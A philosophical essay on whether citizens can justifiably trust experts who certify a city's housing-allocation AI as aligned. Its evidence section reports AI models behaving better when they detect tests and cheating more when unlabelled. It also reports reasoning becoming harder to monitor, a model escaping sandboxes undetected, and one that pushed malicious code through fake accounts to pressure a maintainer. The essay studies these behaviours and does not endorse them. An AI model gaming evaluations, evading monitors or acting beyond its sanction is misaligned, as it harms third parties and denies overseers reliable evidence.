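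Cecilia, a government hydrologist, tells Brianna that the best place to drill a public well is on Brianna's land. Brianna has checked government scientists' claims before and found nothing objectionable, so she agrees, although the well may cost her income. Cecilia relied on simulations, which she didn't mention but wasn't trying to hide. Since the simulations are reliable, Brianna now knows that there is water under her land. If Cecilia had explained her method, Brianna would have been irrational to believe her.

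No argument from premises Brianna accepts could justify the well to her, so on the standard view it isn't publicly justified. But Donahue thinks the usual reasons for that view don't apply here. Cecilia isn't exploiting Brianna's ignorance, since she believes that Brianna would accept her grounds, and she wouldn't impose the well if she believed otherwise. Brianna's acceptance is also stable, because she is unlikely to find out.

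Donahue expects such cases to be common wherever evidence is complicated, time is short and people are free to think for themselves. Those same conditions produce the reasonable disagreement that public justification is meant to address. He suggests that even a 0.1 per cent chance of producing dark knowledge in each listener would produce a great deal of it nationally. At that rate, a country of 100 million would have 100,000 cases. He calls this a "significant minority", which overstates its size, but a theory that requires justification to *every* reasonable citizen still has to cover them.

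One reply is to idealise Brianna. She could have trained as a hydrologist, so perhaps Cecilia's reasons are accessible to her in principle. Donahue objects that if theorists may remove her ignorance, they may remove reasonable disagreement as well. The objection is doubtful, since Rawls thought disagreement would survive better education. A course on simulation would correct one of Brianna's mistakes without changing her religion or politics. A different problem with the reply is that it counts the well as justified to Brianna because of an argument she would reject.

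### An alignment test the applicant would reject

Suppose the housing board wants to know how the AI behaves when nothing suggests that anyone is checking. The board has too few real cases, so it uses a second AI to invent 20,000 household files and a third to judge the rankings. Housing officers check a sample of the third AI's judgements. The board then tells residents that it tested the system on 20,000 files and that the system ranked them by need.

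The applicant believes that the system ranks by need, and if the method the board used to check is reliable, she knows it. But she has read that AI models make things up, and she thinks one AI's opinion of another is worthless. If she heard how the board checked, she would rationally stop believing that the system ranks by need.

The parallel with the well is imperfect, because Donahue stipulates that Cecilia's simulations are sound, while specialists disagree about whether tests like the board's are. If the method is unreliable, the applicant has no knowledge of any kind, only a belief that might happen to be true.

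Whether she has dark knowledge also depends on what the board publishes. In version B she can't discover the method. In version A the method is described somewhere in several thousand pages, and Donahue allows that evidence can be available but too laborious to interpret. In version C the dissent might mention the AI judge in its first paragraph. If it does, she could easily come across the fact that undermines her belief, so she no longer counts as knowing that the system is aligned, even before she reads the dissent. Version C therefore best equips her to judge the board but is also the most likely to make her lose this knowledge. If public justification only required giving citizens true beliefs by reliable means, the city would have a reason to prefer version B.

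### Donahue's alternative: the character of the speaker

Donahue proposes that for testimony to publicly justify a law, the listener must have sufficient reason by her own lights and the speaker must be free of substantial civic vice. Civic vices are dispositions that undermine a community whose members respect one another as free and equal, such as deceitfulness, racism, flagrant negligence about evidence, and a readiness to violate the duties of one's office. Minor lapses, like putting recycling in the wrong bin, don't count. Donahue includes the condition on the speaker because if a law only had to look acceptable, a skilled liar could publicly justify anything. He also considers making the truth of the speaker's grounds the test, but public reason liberals can't let truth alone justify a law.

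He argues that anyone who offers a public justification presents herself as a partner in living together on terms of mutual respect. Someone with serious civic vices isn't such a partner, just as a basketball player who deliberately trips her own side isn't a teammate. He also borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a kidnapper tells a parent to pay the ransom because otherwise the child will die. The kidnapper can't justify the payment by saying this, though an innocent friend could.

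This would make considerable demands on certifiers. A board member who conceals her shares in the vendor couldn't publicly justify the verdict even if her technical work were flawless, and neither could one who signs reports she hasn't read. This would be true even if residents never found out. Anderson's criterion of honesty, by contrast, concerns the signs that citizens can detect, so a clean register of interests might satisfy it even if the member were lying.

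Donahue thinks public justification fails only where people must depend on a vicious speaker and have no readily available alternative. This would give the city a reason to use more than one certifier.

In his dissertation, Donahue also stops treating public justification as a condition of legitimacy. He argues that if it were one, a powerful liar could make a good law illegitimate by turning reasonable people against it. He would instead ask whether the law is justifiable to reasonable people whose beliefs don't come from deception or manipulation. If a rival vendor spread a false story that the housing AI sells residents' data, objections based on the story wouldn't make the rankings illegitimate. The applicant's distrust of AI judges could still count against legitimacy if she acquired it by honest reading.

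### Fuerstein on what makes trust reasonable

Fuerstein (2012), in *Epistemic Trust and Liberal Justification*, also discusses citizens' dependence on one another, but he thinks they need a public exchange of reasons to make their trust warranted. On his account, we have epistemic trust in a speaker when we are disposed to accept what she says because we believe she is reliable enough. Reliability requires both competence and sincerity. Politics is a bad setting for this kind of trust because the stakes are high, the questions are hard, interests conflict, and people can gain by misleading one another. Fuerstein concludes that strong scepticism is the rational starting point.

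Distrust can also create more distrust. He calls it "epistemic alienation" when people become deliberately unreliable because they think others are being unreliable in ways that harm them. His main example is the American debate on global warming. Some conservatives believed that left-wing politics had captured climate science and responded with dogmatism and distortion. Scientists then became reluctant to admit any doubt, which made them look like a closed group. Something similar could happen in the housing city if families low on the list spread false stories about the board and the board stopped publishing dissents for fear of encouraging them.

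Fuerstein thinks that giving reasons in public helps to prevent this. People who must answer objections find it harder to hide bad faith or incompetence. No citizen could follow all these exchanges, but citizens can share the work of monitoring them. A small child can learn from what strangers say if a nearby parent would correct anything untrustworthy. Similarly, a resident can reasonably accept a technical claim if competent people, including some who share her values, could expose it if it were false.

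This is a better basis for the applicant's trust than the board's character alone, because it lets somebody discover a lapse. It also explains what is wrong with version B without requiring her to read the tests. Fuerstein allows some government secrecy and some closed debate among experts, but starts from a strong presumption in favour of disclosure.

His argument is about when trust is warranted, and it doesn't directly show when power is legitimate. He also concedes that too many reasons might overwhelm people and simpler signs of trustworthiness might work well enough. If they do, public reason-giving is less necessary than he claims, and the city could rely more on registers and track records.

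### Deference or permissiveness

In *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, Reid (2024) doubts that existing theories of public justification can find a stable position between trusting experts too much and too little. He uses an example from Kogelmann and Stich's *When Public Reason Falls Silent* (2021), in which health insurance regulation under the US Affordable Care Act relies on mathematical modelling that very few people understand. If everyone must be able to accept the factual basis of a law on their own terms, this fairly mainstream policy isn't publicly justified. But if officials may treat the models as established anyway, they may dismiss doubters as unreasonable for not understanding models that those doubters had no realistic chance of understanding.

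According to Reid, Kogelmann and his co-author conclude that public justification may imply a strongly libertarian position, because very few laws can be justified to all reasonable people without asking them for something close to blind faith. Reid finds this unacceptable in the case of COVID-19, since it would rule out any effective response to the pandemic. This is a serious objection, though a committed libertarian might accept that consequence.

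Reid considers several solutions and finds problems with each. Treating scientific findings as public reasons didn't settle much in the pandemic, because experts disagreed about so many policies. The findings could exclude obvious errors, such as Donald Trump's suggestion that sunlight inside the body might treat the disease, but they left a wide range of views. Asking citizens to judge the experts works best when only a few cranks dispute a clear consensus. Requiring citizens to work harder against their own biases would exclude many who already reason normally or even well. Someone who grew up in a community that distrusts scientists may be as careful as anyone else and still hold false beliefs, and she might lose friends if she changed her mind.

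He concludes that current theories tend either to demand nearly uncritical deference or to accept almost any factual claim. In the housing city, if the board's verdict counts as established, a resident who doubts it is unreasonable. If it doesn't, her neighbour's theory that the AI favours people with short surnames may seem to have the same standing as the verdict.

Reid distinguishes whether a claim that few can verify may support a law from whether it is unreasonable to reject that claim. Keeping these questions separate makes the dilemma less severe. The city could allow the board's verdict as a reason without calling doubters unreasonable, and it could still dismiss the surname theory if anyone could disprove it by sorting the list. But under a theory that gives every reasonable citizen a veto, the verdict would then not justify the ranking to the doubters. The city would have to justify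 its procedure for deciding under doubt instead, which is closer to Estlund's approach.

The libertarian conclusion also fits housing badly, because any formula the city used instead of the AI's would probably depend on overcrowding and health statistics that few residents could check either.

### Whether certifiers may withhold what citizens would misread

Suppose the board surveys residents and learns that many would reject any test judged by an AI, but the board is sure they are mistaken. Donahue's theory may seem to let the board leave the AI judge out of its report, since residents would then gain knowledge they would otherwise refuse.

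After the survey, the board can't claim to be innocent as Cecilia was. She was innocent because she thought Brianna would accept her grounds, and she would have held back if she had known otherwise. If the board omits its method to win acceptance, it is doing what the official with the dowsing rod did, except that its method works. A board that avoided asking residents to preserve its innocence would be little better, and might count as flagrantly negligent.

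Donahue is more permissive about simplification. He says speakers can reasonably present scientific results as more certain than they are, because lay people misread probabilities. He cites research in which people often took "very likely" to mean a chance of about 70 per cent or less, when it was meant to convey a chance above 90 per cent. Such simplification is harmless enough for "smoking causes cancer", but in certification it could remove what residents most need to know. If the board thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the system is aligned, telling residents "the system is aligned" hides a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't. Donahue replies to proposals for publishing more about probabilities that many citizens are too busy to use the information, but this is a weak objection to printing one number.

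Donahue's account of default trust may permit a well-established board to decline to explain something to one resident. The account gives much less support to preventing everyone from examining the matter, because on his view public justification depends on facts about the board's grounds and its members' character, and somebody needs access to the files to discover when those facts are bad. If the board has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, it could show them only to an outside monitor, so that residents wouldn't have to rely on the board alone.

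### What would settle the dispute

Both sides base their view on respect for people who can reason for themselves. Defenders of the standard view think officials show this respect by acting on reasons that citizens would accept. Donahue thinks an honest speaker can show it even when she unknowingly acts on reasons that citizens would reject.

In Donahue's arguments about character, the examples of the teammate and the kidnapper suggest that vice can prevent a speaker from justifying something, but they don't show that an honest speaker succeeds when her grounds are unacceptable to the listener. For that he relies on the claim that the standard view can't be satisfied in realistic conditions. But a defender of that view could say that Cecilia violated the requirement and has an excellent excuse. Donahue sees this difficulty and says in a footnote that a theory must explain why a faultless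 error fulfils the principle of public justification rather than excusably violating it.

Settling this point would go a long way towards resolving the dispute. One approach is to ask what Cecilia would owe Brianna if the truth came out. Someone who misses an appointment because her train broke down has an excuse, but she still owes an explanation and perhaps an apology, neither of which she would owe if she had kept the appointment. It seems natural that Brianna could demand an explanation, which suggests that Cecilia had only an excuse. Donahue could answer that Brianna's reason for accepting the well disappears when she learns about the simulations, so Cecilia's duty to explain begins then and doesn't show that she did anything wrong before.

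The decisive question is therefore whether Brianna has a complaint about the time *before* she found out, when the well was already on her land and Cecilia was honest and correct. If she does, the standard view is right about what justification requires, even if busy societies often fail to meet that requirement. If her only complaint is that she now needs an answer, trusted testimony was enough until she asked.

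## Whether certifying an AI as aligned is a settled technical finding

Trusting experts is easiest to defend when they report settled facts, as a surveyor does when she measures a plot of land. The housing board needs more trust than a surveyor does if specialists still dispute what alignment tests show, or if its verdict depends partly on which mistakes its members would rather risk.

### The evidence in late 2026

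The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before their developers release them. The institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that "alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

Developers therefore depend on monitoring. They commonly have one AI review another's actions and written plans so that they can stop it before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected. One of these is AI models' tendency to reason in writing. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without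 writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take such a student six minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers predict that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though the researchers call the two measures they used imperfect proxies. If the housing board reads the AI's reasoning to learn why it ranks one family above another, that reasoning may be getting less informative.

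When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and OpenAI sees it in its newer models too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). An aligned system could suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so evaluation awareness isn't misconduct. But when a system that suspects a test behaves well, a certifier can't tell whether the suspicion caused the good behaviour.

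A small experiment suggests that models sometimes behave better when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. A certifier who saw only the labelled runs would greatly overestimate the improvement, because the newer model cheated about an eighth as often as the older one in those runs but about three-fifths as often in the unlabelled ones. The comparison used a single task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls the results very tentative.

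Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in its models' safety, but calls this caveat too vague to use. Anthropic had examined the model's internals during its behavioural audits and scored whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Awareness did so in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. (The 96 per cent in AISI's test is a weaker measure, of how often the model considered that it might be in a test.) But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems fair, because a reader who knows only that awareness mattered can't tell how far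 to discount the good results.

Anthropic makes its general case about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, before the release of Mythos 5.2. It considers severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment "very unlikely" in the models covered. It gives four supporting arguments, rating such misalignment "unlikely" on the basis of two and "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of the others. Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only to the extent that they are independent, as with Goldman's second opinions. If models often recognise tests, that could weaken the arguments from both the latest alignment assessment and experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

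The housing board also couldn't simply adopt a company's rating, because the rating measures something else. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post explaining Anthropic's report, describes its three subjects as threat models of catastrophic risks. A model might be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still rank households by the wrong criteria.

OpenAI is developing safety cases like those that other dangerous industries use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection, including containment, alignment tests and monitoring, with reviews before a model moves from research to staff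 use and before release. Layers are sensible when a developer doesn't expect any one check to be conclusive, and for the same reason a certifier shouldn't treat passing one check as a finding that the system is aligned.

### What specialists dispute

An accident during testing has produced the clearest published disagreements. In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model acted against people outside the test. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

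Anthropic had previously assessed Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to one of its best-behaved models, slightly behind another, and ahead of all its other predecessors. It had also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals, which is the kind of fault that appeared in July. A certificate that said only "aligned" would have left out that warning.

Specialists have disagreed about whether incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems are evidence of misalignment. Testers had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were the result of a misconfigured test "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from that claim. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity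 incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the July evaluation in simulation to test the excuse that the model believed its targets were simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that they were simulated people, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of failed alignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their recommendation is persuasive, because an honest mistake about the facts can't explain an attack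 by a model that gets those facts right when asked.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. A certifier needs to know which, because better training would probably make a model safer in a housing office, while better recognition of tests might not.

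Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic more mildly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three researchers at the evaluation organisation METR, relies only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the researchers say it made no redactions and that they didn't change their conclusions. Mowshowitz sums up METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. If so, the reviewers must have other grounds for thinking the risk is low, and a citizen relying on their agreement would want to know what those are.

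METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which is about AI that speeds up AI research, not about misalignment. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low but disagreed about its threshold for an early warning, because they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

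These specialists come close to agreeing about the limits of their own methods. AISI writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness is poorly understood. In one set of sabotage tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 never actively continued an attempt at sabotage, while Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time. AISI still asked readers to interpret the results cautiously, because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misconduct. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. An applicant who used Anderson's method to look for a consensus would therefore find agreement that nobody can yet guarantee what the board's certificate seems to promise.

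### How a threshold weighs one error against another

Better science could let the certifying board know exactly how often its tests go wrong, but the board would still have to decide how strict to be.

Imagine 1,000 systems that vendors submit for certification, of which 40 are misaligned and 960 are sound. The board can use either of two tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems it certifies | 4 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
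| Sound systems it certifies | 912 of 960 | 768 of 960 |
| Sound systems it withholds | 48 | 192 |
| Misaligned share of certified systems | 4 of 916 (0.44%) | 1 of 769 (0.13%) |

Test 2 keeps three more misaligned systems out of office but withholds 144 more sound ones. Let *m* be the harm of one misaligned system in office and *w* the harm of withholding one sound system. The total harm is 4*m* + 48*w* with test 1 and *m* + 192*w* with test 2. Test 2 does less harm only if 3*m* is greater than 144*w*, so putting one misaligned system in office must be more than 48 times as harmful as withholding one sound system.

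Suppose a city board must decide whether the evidence that an AI is aligned is strong enough to let it allocate public housing. Machine learning can't settle that question, because the answer also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If the board certifies a misaligned system, the system might pass over families in desperate need for years. If the board rejects a sound one, officials may take longer to draw up the housing list, and homes may stand empty in the meantime. Comparing these harms is a moral judgement, and two equally expert certifiers could make it differently.

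The figure of 48 also depends on how common misalignment is, which nobody is likely to know. With these two tests, the break-even point is always twice the ratio of sound systems to misaligned ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems were misaligned, the break-even point would be 198, and if 200 were, it would be 8. So when the board splits over which test to use, nobody can tell from the votes alone whether its members disagree about the facts, about the relative badness of the errors, or about both.

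Evaluation awareness makes the certificate less reliable. Suppose test 1 catches only half of the misaligned systems because the others recognise the test and behave well. Then 20 misaligned systems pass along with the same 912 sound ones, and the misaligned share of certified systems rises from 0.44 to about 2.1 per cent. Without any test the share would be 4 per cent, so the certificate would only roughly halve the risk. The board would have little chance of noticing, since it would approve 932 systems instead of 916.

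A stricter test would not necessarily help either. If the same 20 systems also recognise test 2 and pass it, test 2 certifies as many misaligned systems as test 1 while denying certification to 144 more sound ones. It would then be worse however the board weighed the two kinds of error.

### Badano's argument that scientific advisers must follow public reason

"Inductive risk" is philosophers of science's term for the chance of being wrong when drawing a general conclusion from limited evidence. *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* (Badano 2025) reports a near consensus in the field that this risk makes value judgements unavoidable, although the view has critics. Observations never completely prove a general claim, so someone who asserts that mask mandates slow the spread of a virus has to decide how much evidence is enough. Accuracy and explanatory power don't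 settle that, so she also has to consider how bad it would be to wrongly assert or wrongly deny the claim.

Analysts also make such judgements well before the final verdict. In one of Badano's examples, a study of science and engineering departments found that they kept 41 per cent of women and 47.2 per cent of men in their posts over the period it covered. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce it, is below 0.05. One standard test gives 0.047 for this gap and another gives exactly 0.05. Both tests are accurate here, but the first is more likely to raise a false alarm and the second to miss a real problem. Whether the gap counts as significant therefore depends on which error the analyst would rather risk.

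Figures about AI involve similar choices. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts. Earlier models stayed below 15 per cent. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the count excludes runs in which the model refused to try. It refused in 64 per cent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. The 45 per cent figure is more useful for assessing the danger from a model that has decided to escape, while the 16 per cent figure is more useful for estimating how often to expect an escape.

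Badano thinks public reason liberals, himself included, have overlooked this. The standards he and Bonotti took from Kuhn, such as accuracy and simplicity, concern only knowledge. Rawls, too, treated science as a source of information that legislators and judges combine with values, so he exempted scientists from the duty to reason publicly. Badano argues that scientists who advise governments have that duty, for two reasons.

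Advisers already mix facts with values, as people do in public reasoning, and those values may decide policy without anyone noticing. Suppose a government wants to keep an epidemic from growing and asks its advisers whether it still needs a lockdown. If the advisers care above all about the interests of industry, they will demand very strong evidence before saying yes. The government may then lift the lockdown based on "facts" that depend partly on a value it could never have defended to the public.

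Badano therefore requires advisers to make their value judgements within a conception of justice that meets three conditions. It must not depend on a religion or any other comprehensive view of life. It must treat citizens as free and equal and accept that they will disagree. It must give basic rights, liberties and opportunities priority over the general good. In the example about university departments, he thinks advisers should count the gap as significant, because discrimination threatens women's opportunities while a needless programme only costs money.

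Researchers outside government don't have to follow these rules, but they should disclose their value judgements, so that advisers can work out what the results would have been with different ones. Badano doesn't think politicians could do this themselves. He follows the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, who argues that the judgements in a study interact with the evidence in ways too complicated for non-experts to disentangle.

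The argument applies even more strongly to the housing board, because its verdict informs the council and also lets the AI's rankings bind people. A member couldn't choose the lenient test on the grounds that humanity's destiny is to hand government over to machines, or that she cares less about the families a misaligned system would probably neglect.

Badano's order of priority may not settle which test the board should choose. If certifying a misaligned system threatened families' fair access to housing, and withholding a sound one only cost the city money, the board should lean towards test 2. But withholding a sound system might leave the families with a list that the mayor's friends can influence, and then both errors would threaten fair access to housing. Even when the order of priority favours one test, it doesn't determine whether the right ratio is 20 or 200. Badano accepts that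 advisers may reasonably disagree and may have to vote.

The applicant can't judge whether test 1 really passes only four misaligned systems in 40, but his view implies that she can judge whether one misaligned system in office is over 48 times as bad as one sound system withheld. Badano wants advisers to be open about how values affect their conclusions. If the board did this, she could assess at least the value judgments in its verdict. Its dissents would also be more useful if dissenters stated whether they doubted the tests or minded a particular error more than their colleagues did.

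### Letting the council set the threshold

One could reply that experts need not make any of these judgements, because the council could decide how much risk is acceptable and the board could just measure it. For example, the council might rule that no more than one in 500 certified systems may be misaligned. Test 1 would exceed that limit, at one in 229, and test 2 would meet it, at one in 769, so the board would have no moral choice to make.

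Badano would welcome some of this. He thinks advisers to a single government should use that government's conception of justice instead of their own, provided it is reasonable, because this is more democratic. He makes an exception for committees that mainly publish reports, since later governments and other countries also use the reports. Defenders of value-free science, such as the philosopher Gregor Betz, would go further and have experts report how uncertain they are, so that politicians can decide what to do about it.

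The reply works for the largest choice, which is how much risk to tolerate. The council would make that choice instead of the board deciding it in private, and the council is accountable to residents, who can argue about the level of risk. Tucker wants politicians to set the same kind of standard for financial stability.

Setting the threshold politically makes the experts' value judgements fewer and easier to see, but it doesn't remove them. The board would still have to decide whether a test meets the limit. Its members wouldn't know about the 40 misaligned systems in advance, so they would have to estimate how many there are and how many would pass, and decide how sure they need to be of those estimates. The council could also set the required level of confidence, but it couldn't foresee every later choice, such as whether to count refusals or whether an ambiguous transcript shows misconduct.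 And if specialists' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of ten, a limit of one in 500 would look precise, but whoever chose the estimate would in effect decide whether the test met it.

### Whether a council can define "aligned"

The council would have more trouble deciding what the board should measure. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. This is a reasonable working definition for a laboratory, but a city would also have to specify whose intentions count, because the council, the agency and the vendor may have wanted different things from the same system.

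Some words both describe and evaluate. Badano mentions Hilary Putnam's discussion of these "thick concepts", such as "danger". "Aligned" seems to be another. Someone who calls the housing AI aligned describes how it behaves and also judges that its mistakes are tolerable and that its way of ranking counts as serving need.

The council could turn part of this into rules that a technician can check. It might require that two households with the same facts get the same rank whether or not they are likely to appeal, and that the AI use no information from outside the application. It could also settle the dispute about simulations for its own purposes by ruling that harmful conduct counts as misaligned even if the system's reasoning mentions being in a test. That rule would be sensible, and residents could discuss it without understanding machine learning.

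However, no list of rules would cover everything, and people want evidence of alignment largely because they worry about conduct that nobody thought to prohibit. A system could obey every listed rule and go wrong in some other way, and its certificate would still be correct under the council's definition. If the council added "and otherwise serves the purpose of the housing law" to prevent this, the board would have to interpret the phrase, which would again involve value judgements.

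Legislatures have the same problem with words like "safe". They write the word into law, and regulators and courts spend decades working out what it covers. The council could let the meaning of "aligned" develop in a similar way, if the board published each interpretation with its reasons and the council could overrule it. The meaning can become more definite over time, but it can't be settled in advance by choosing a number, as a threshold can.

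### What would settle the evidence and the values

The most direct way to measure how well an alignment test works is to try it on systems with known faults. Researchers could deliberately train some systems to be misaligned, mix them with sound ones, and give them to certifiers who don't know which are which. If a test caught all of 120 misaligned systems, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 2.5 per cent of similar systems. That estimate may not apply to systems that become misaligned by accident, because planted faults may be easier to find.

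Researchers would also need to run the benchmark-label experiment on a larger scale, with many tasks and many models, to distinguish models that behave well from models that are good at recognising tests. If a model behaved equally well whether or not it suspected a test, certifiers would have much better grounds for trusting their results. Such experiments need some situations that the model believes are real, and these are hard to construct when the model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time. AISI and Anthropic could still make progress by agreeing in advance which result would show that training had improved the newer models, and which would show that they had only become better at noticing evaluations. The evidence would be close to settled if independent groups using different methods reached the same verdicts, and if the number of later incidents matched their forecasts.

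No experiment will show how much worse one error is than another, but sometimes the board can choose a test without settling on an exact ratio. It could publish the break-even figure and ask what ratios residents are prepared to defend. If nearly everyone thought putting a misaligned system in office was at least 100 times as bad as withholding a sound one, test 2 would be the better choice under all those views, and the board could use it without favoring any of them. If the answers ranged from 10 to 200, the choice between the tests would depend on whose answer the board used. The residents would then have to settle it politically, and knowing more about AI wouldn't entitle the board's members to a greater say.

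## Whether an AI more capable than any human changes the answer

So far, human specialists have understood the housing AI best. Suppose instead that the AI were more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, calls rule by such an AI "AI epistocracy". He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to it, but he still rejects it for a reason that would hold however good the AI became.

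### Objections that lose force against an AI ruler

The familiar objections mostly concern some people ruling others. One of them, Estlund's demographic objection, is that educated voters may share a hidden bias that does more harm than their education does good. An AI that is more likely than anyone else to decide correctly can't have a bias that bad, because its accuracy already reflects any mistakes its biases cause. But an AI that is more accurate overall can still be less accurate for a particular group. It might rank 95 per cent of households correctly when officials manage 85 per cent, and still do worse than the officials for the 5 per cent of households with a disabled member.

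Another objection to epistocracy is that it insults the people it leaves out, since giving graduates extra votes implies that they are wiser than their neighbours. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman doubts that this objection applies to an "algocrat", his name for an AI that rules by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Nobody would dispute its intellectual superiority, and it wouldn't live among its subjects or expect social privileges. All residents would be equally subject to it, so none would rank below a neighbour.

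An AI could be more reliable than all voters together, as Donahue's definition assumes, because real voters share many of their mistakes. This weakens the defence of democracy that appeals to the wisdom of crowds. Lechterman concludes that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to regard handing power to a reliable algocrat as a moral obligation. Brennan's principle that people have a right to competent decisions would also count in the AI's favour.

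Estlund's question about what makes the expert boss still applies to an AI more capable than any human, because it doesn't depend on the expert being human or on doubt about what the expert knows. Even if the AI were right about every ranking, the city would still need a justification that all qualified points of view could accept.

### Suspicion of the people who build and certify it

Donahue defines the AI as superior, but the applicant has only the word of the people who built and certified it, and they might have hidden biases of their own.

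Suppose the vendor trained the housing AI on 30 people's judgements about which households were neediest, and all 30 grew up with their own bedroom. The AI may have learned to treat a shared bedroom as a worse hardship than a damp flat. If the same people, or others like them, also wrote the answers for the vendor's tests, the AI would score very well.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates two objections to letting experts choose an AI's values. One is that it could have bad consequences, such as greater inequality. The other is that the experts would be imposing their values on everyone else or dominating them, which would be objectionable whatever the consequences. Better performance could answer the first objection, but it couldn't show that 30 people were entitled to decide what "need" means for 9,000 households.

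Lechterman suggests that a truly intelligent algocrat would correct for bias in its sources, since it would have read the sociology of inequality and all the research on algorithmic bias. It might, but the applicant would have to take somebody's word that it had succeeded. The demographic objection therefore fails if everyone can see that the AI is better, but any real government would start with an AI that a few people say is better, and the objection applies to that AI.

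### Collective moral achievement

Donahue himself objects that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He presents this as a new reason to value democracy.

If a country's citizens campaign for decades against slavery, win the argument and change the law, the country has done something it can be proud of. If an AI had issued the same law, individuals could still have sheltered people who escaped, but the country as a body wouldn't have abolished slavery.

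The same example shows how much harm the objection has to outweigh. If the AI would have abolished slavery forty years sooner, nobody could justify the delay to the enslaved by saying that their fellow citizens were working towards a moral achievement. The objection is more convincing where the AI's advantage is small, or where a question, such as how to weigh overcrowding against years of waiting, has several decent answers.

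A defender of AI rule could say that setting up a just AI government would itself be a great collective achievement. This is plausible for the generation that does it. Their grandchildren would have little left to decide, and a people adds to its record over time. But Donahue asks only for an adequate opportunity, which seems compatible with leaving a lot to machines. The city could let the AI predict which families would fall ill in damp flats and still decide for itself how much illness should count.

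Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't show that legitimacy depends on what citizens can assess, because citizens who could verify every claim about their AI ruler would lose the same opportunity. The objection may also show only that democracy is preferable, not that coercion is impermissible without it.

Lechterman discusses a related worry, that people would feel alienated from a social world they had no part in making, even if the AI ran it in their interests. He thinks it is unclear how much this matters, because many people might accept alienation in exchange for much less injustice. He cites a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans and over 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. Those figures suggest that many people would accept this exchange, though they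 might still lose something by it.

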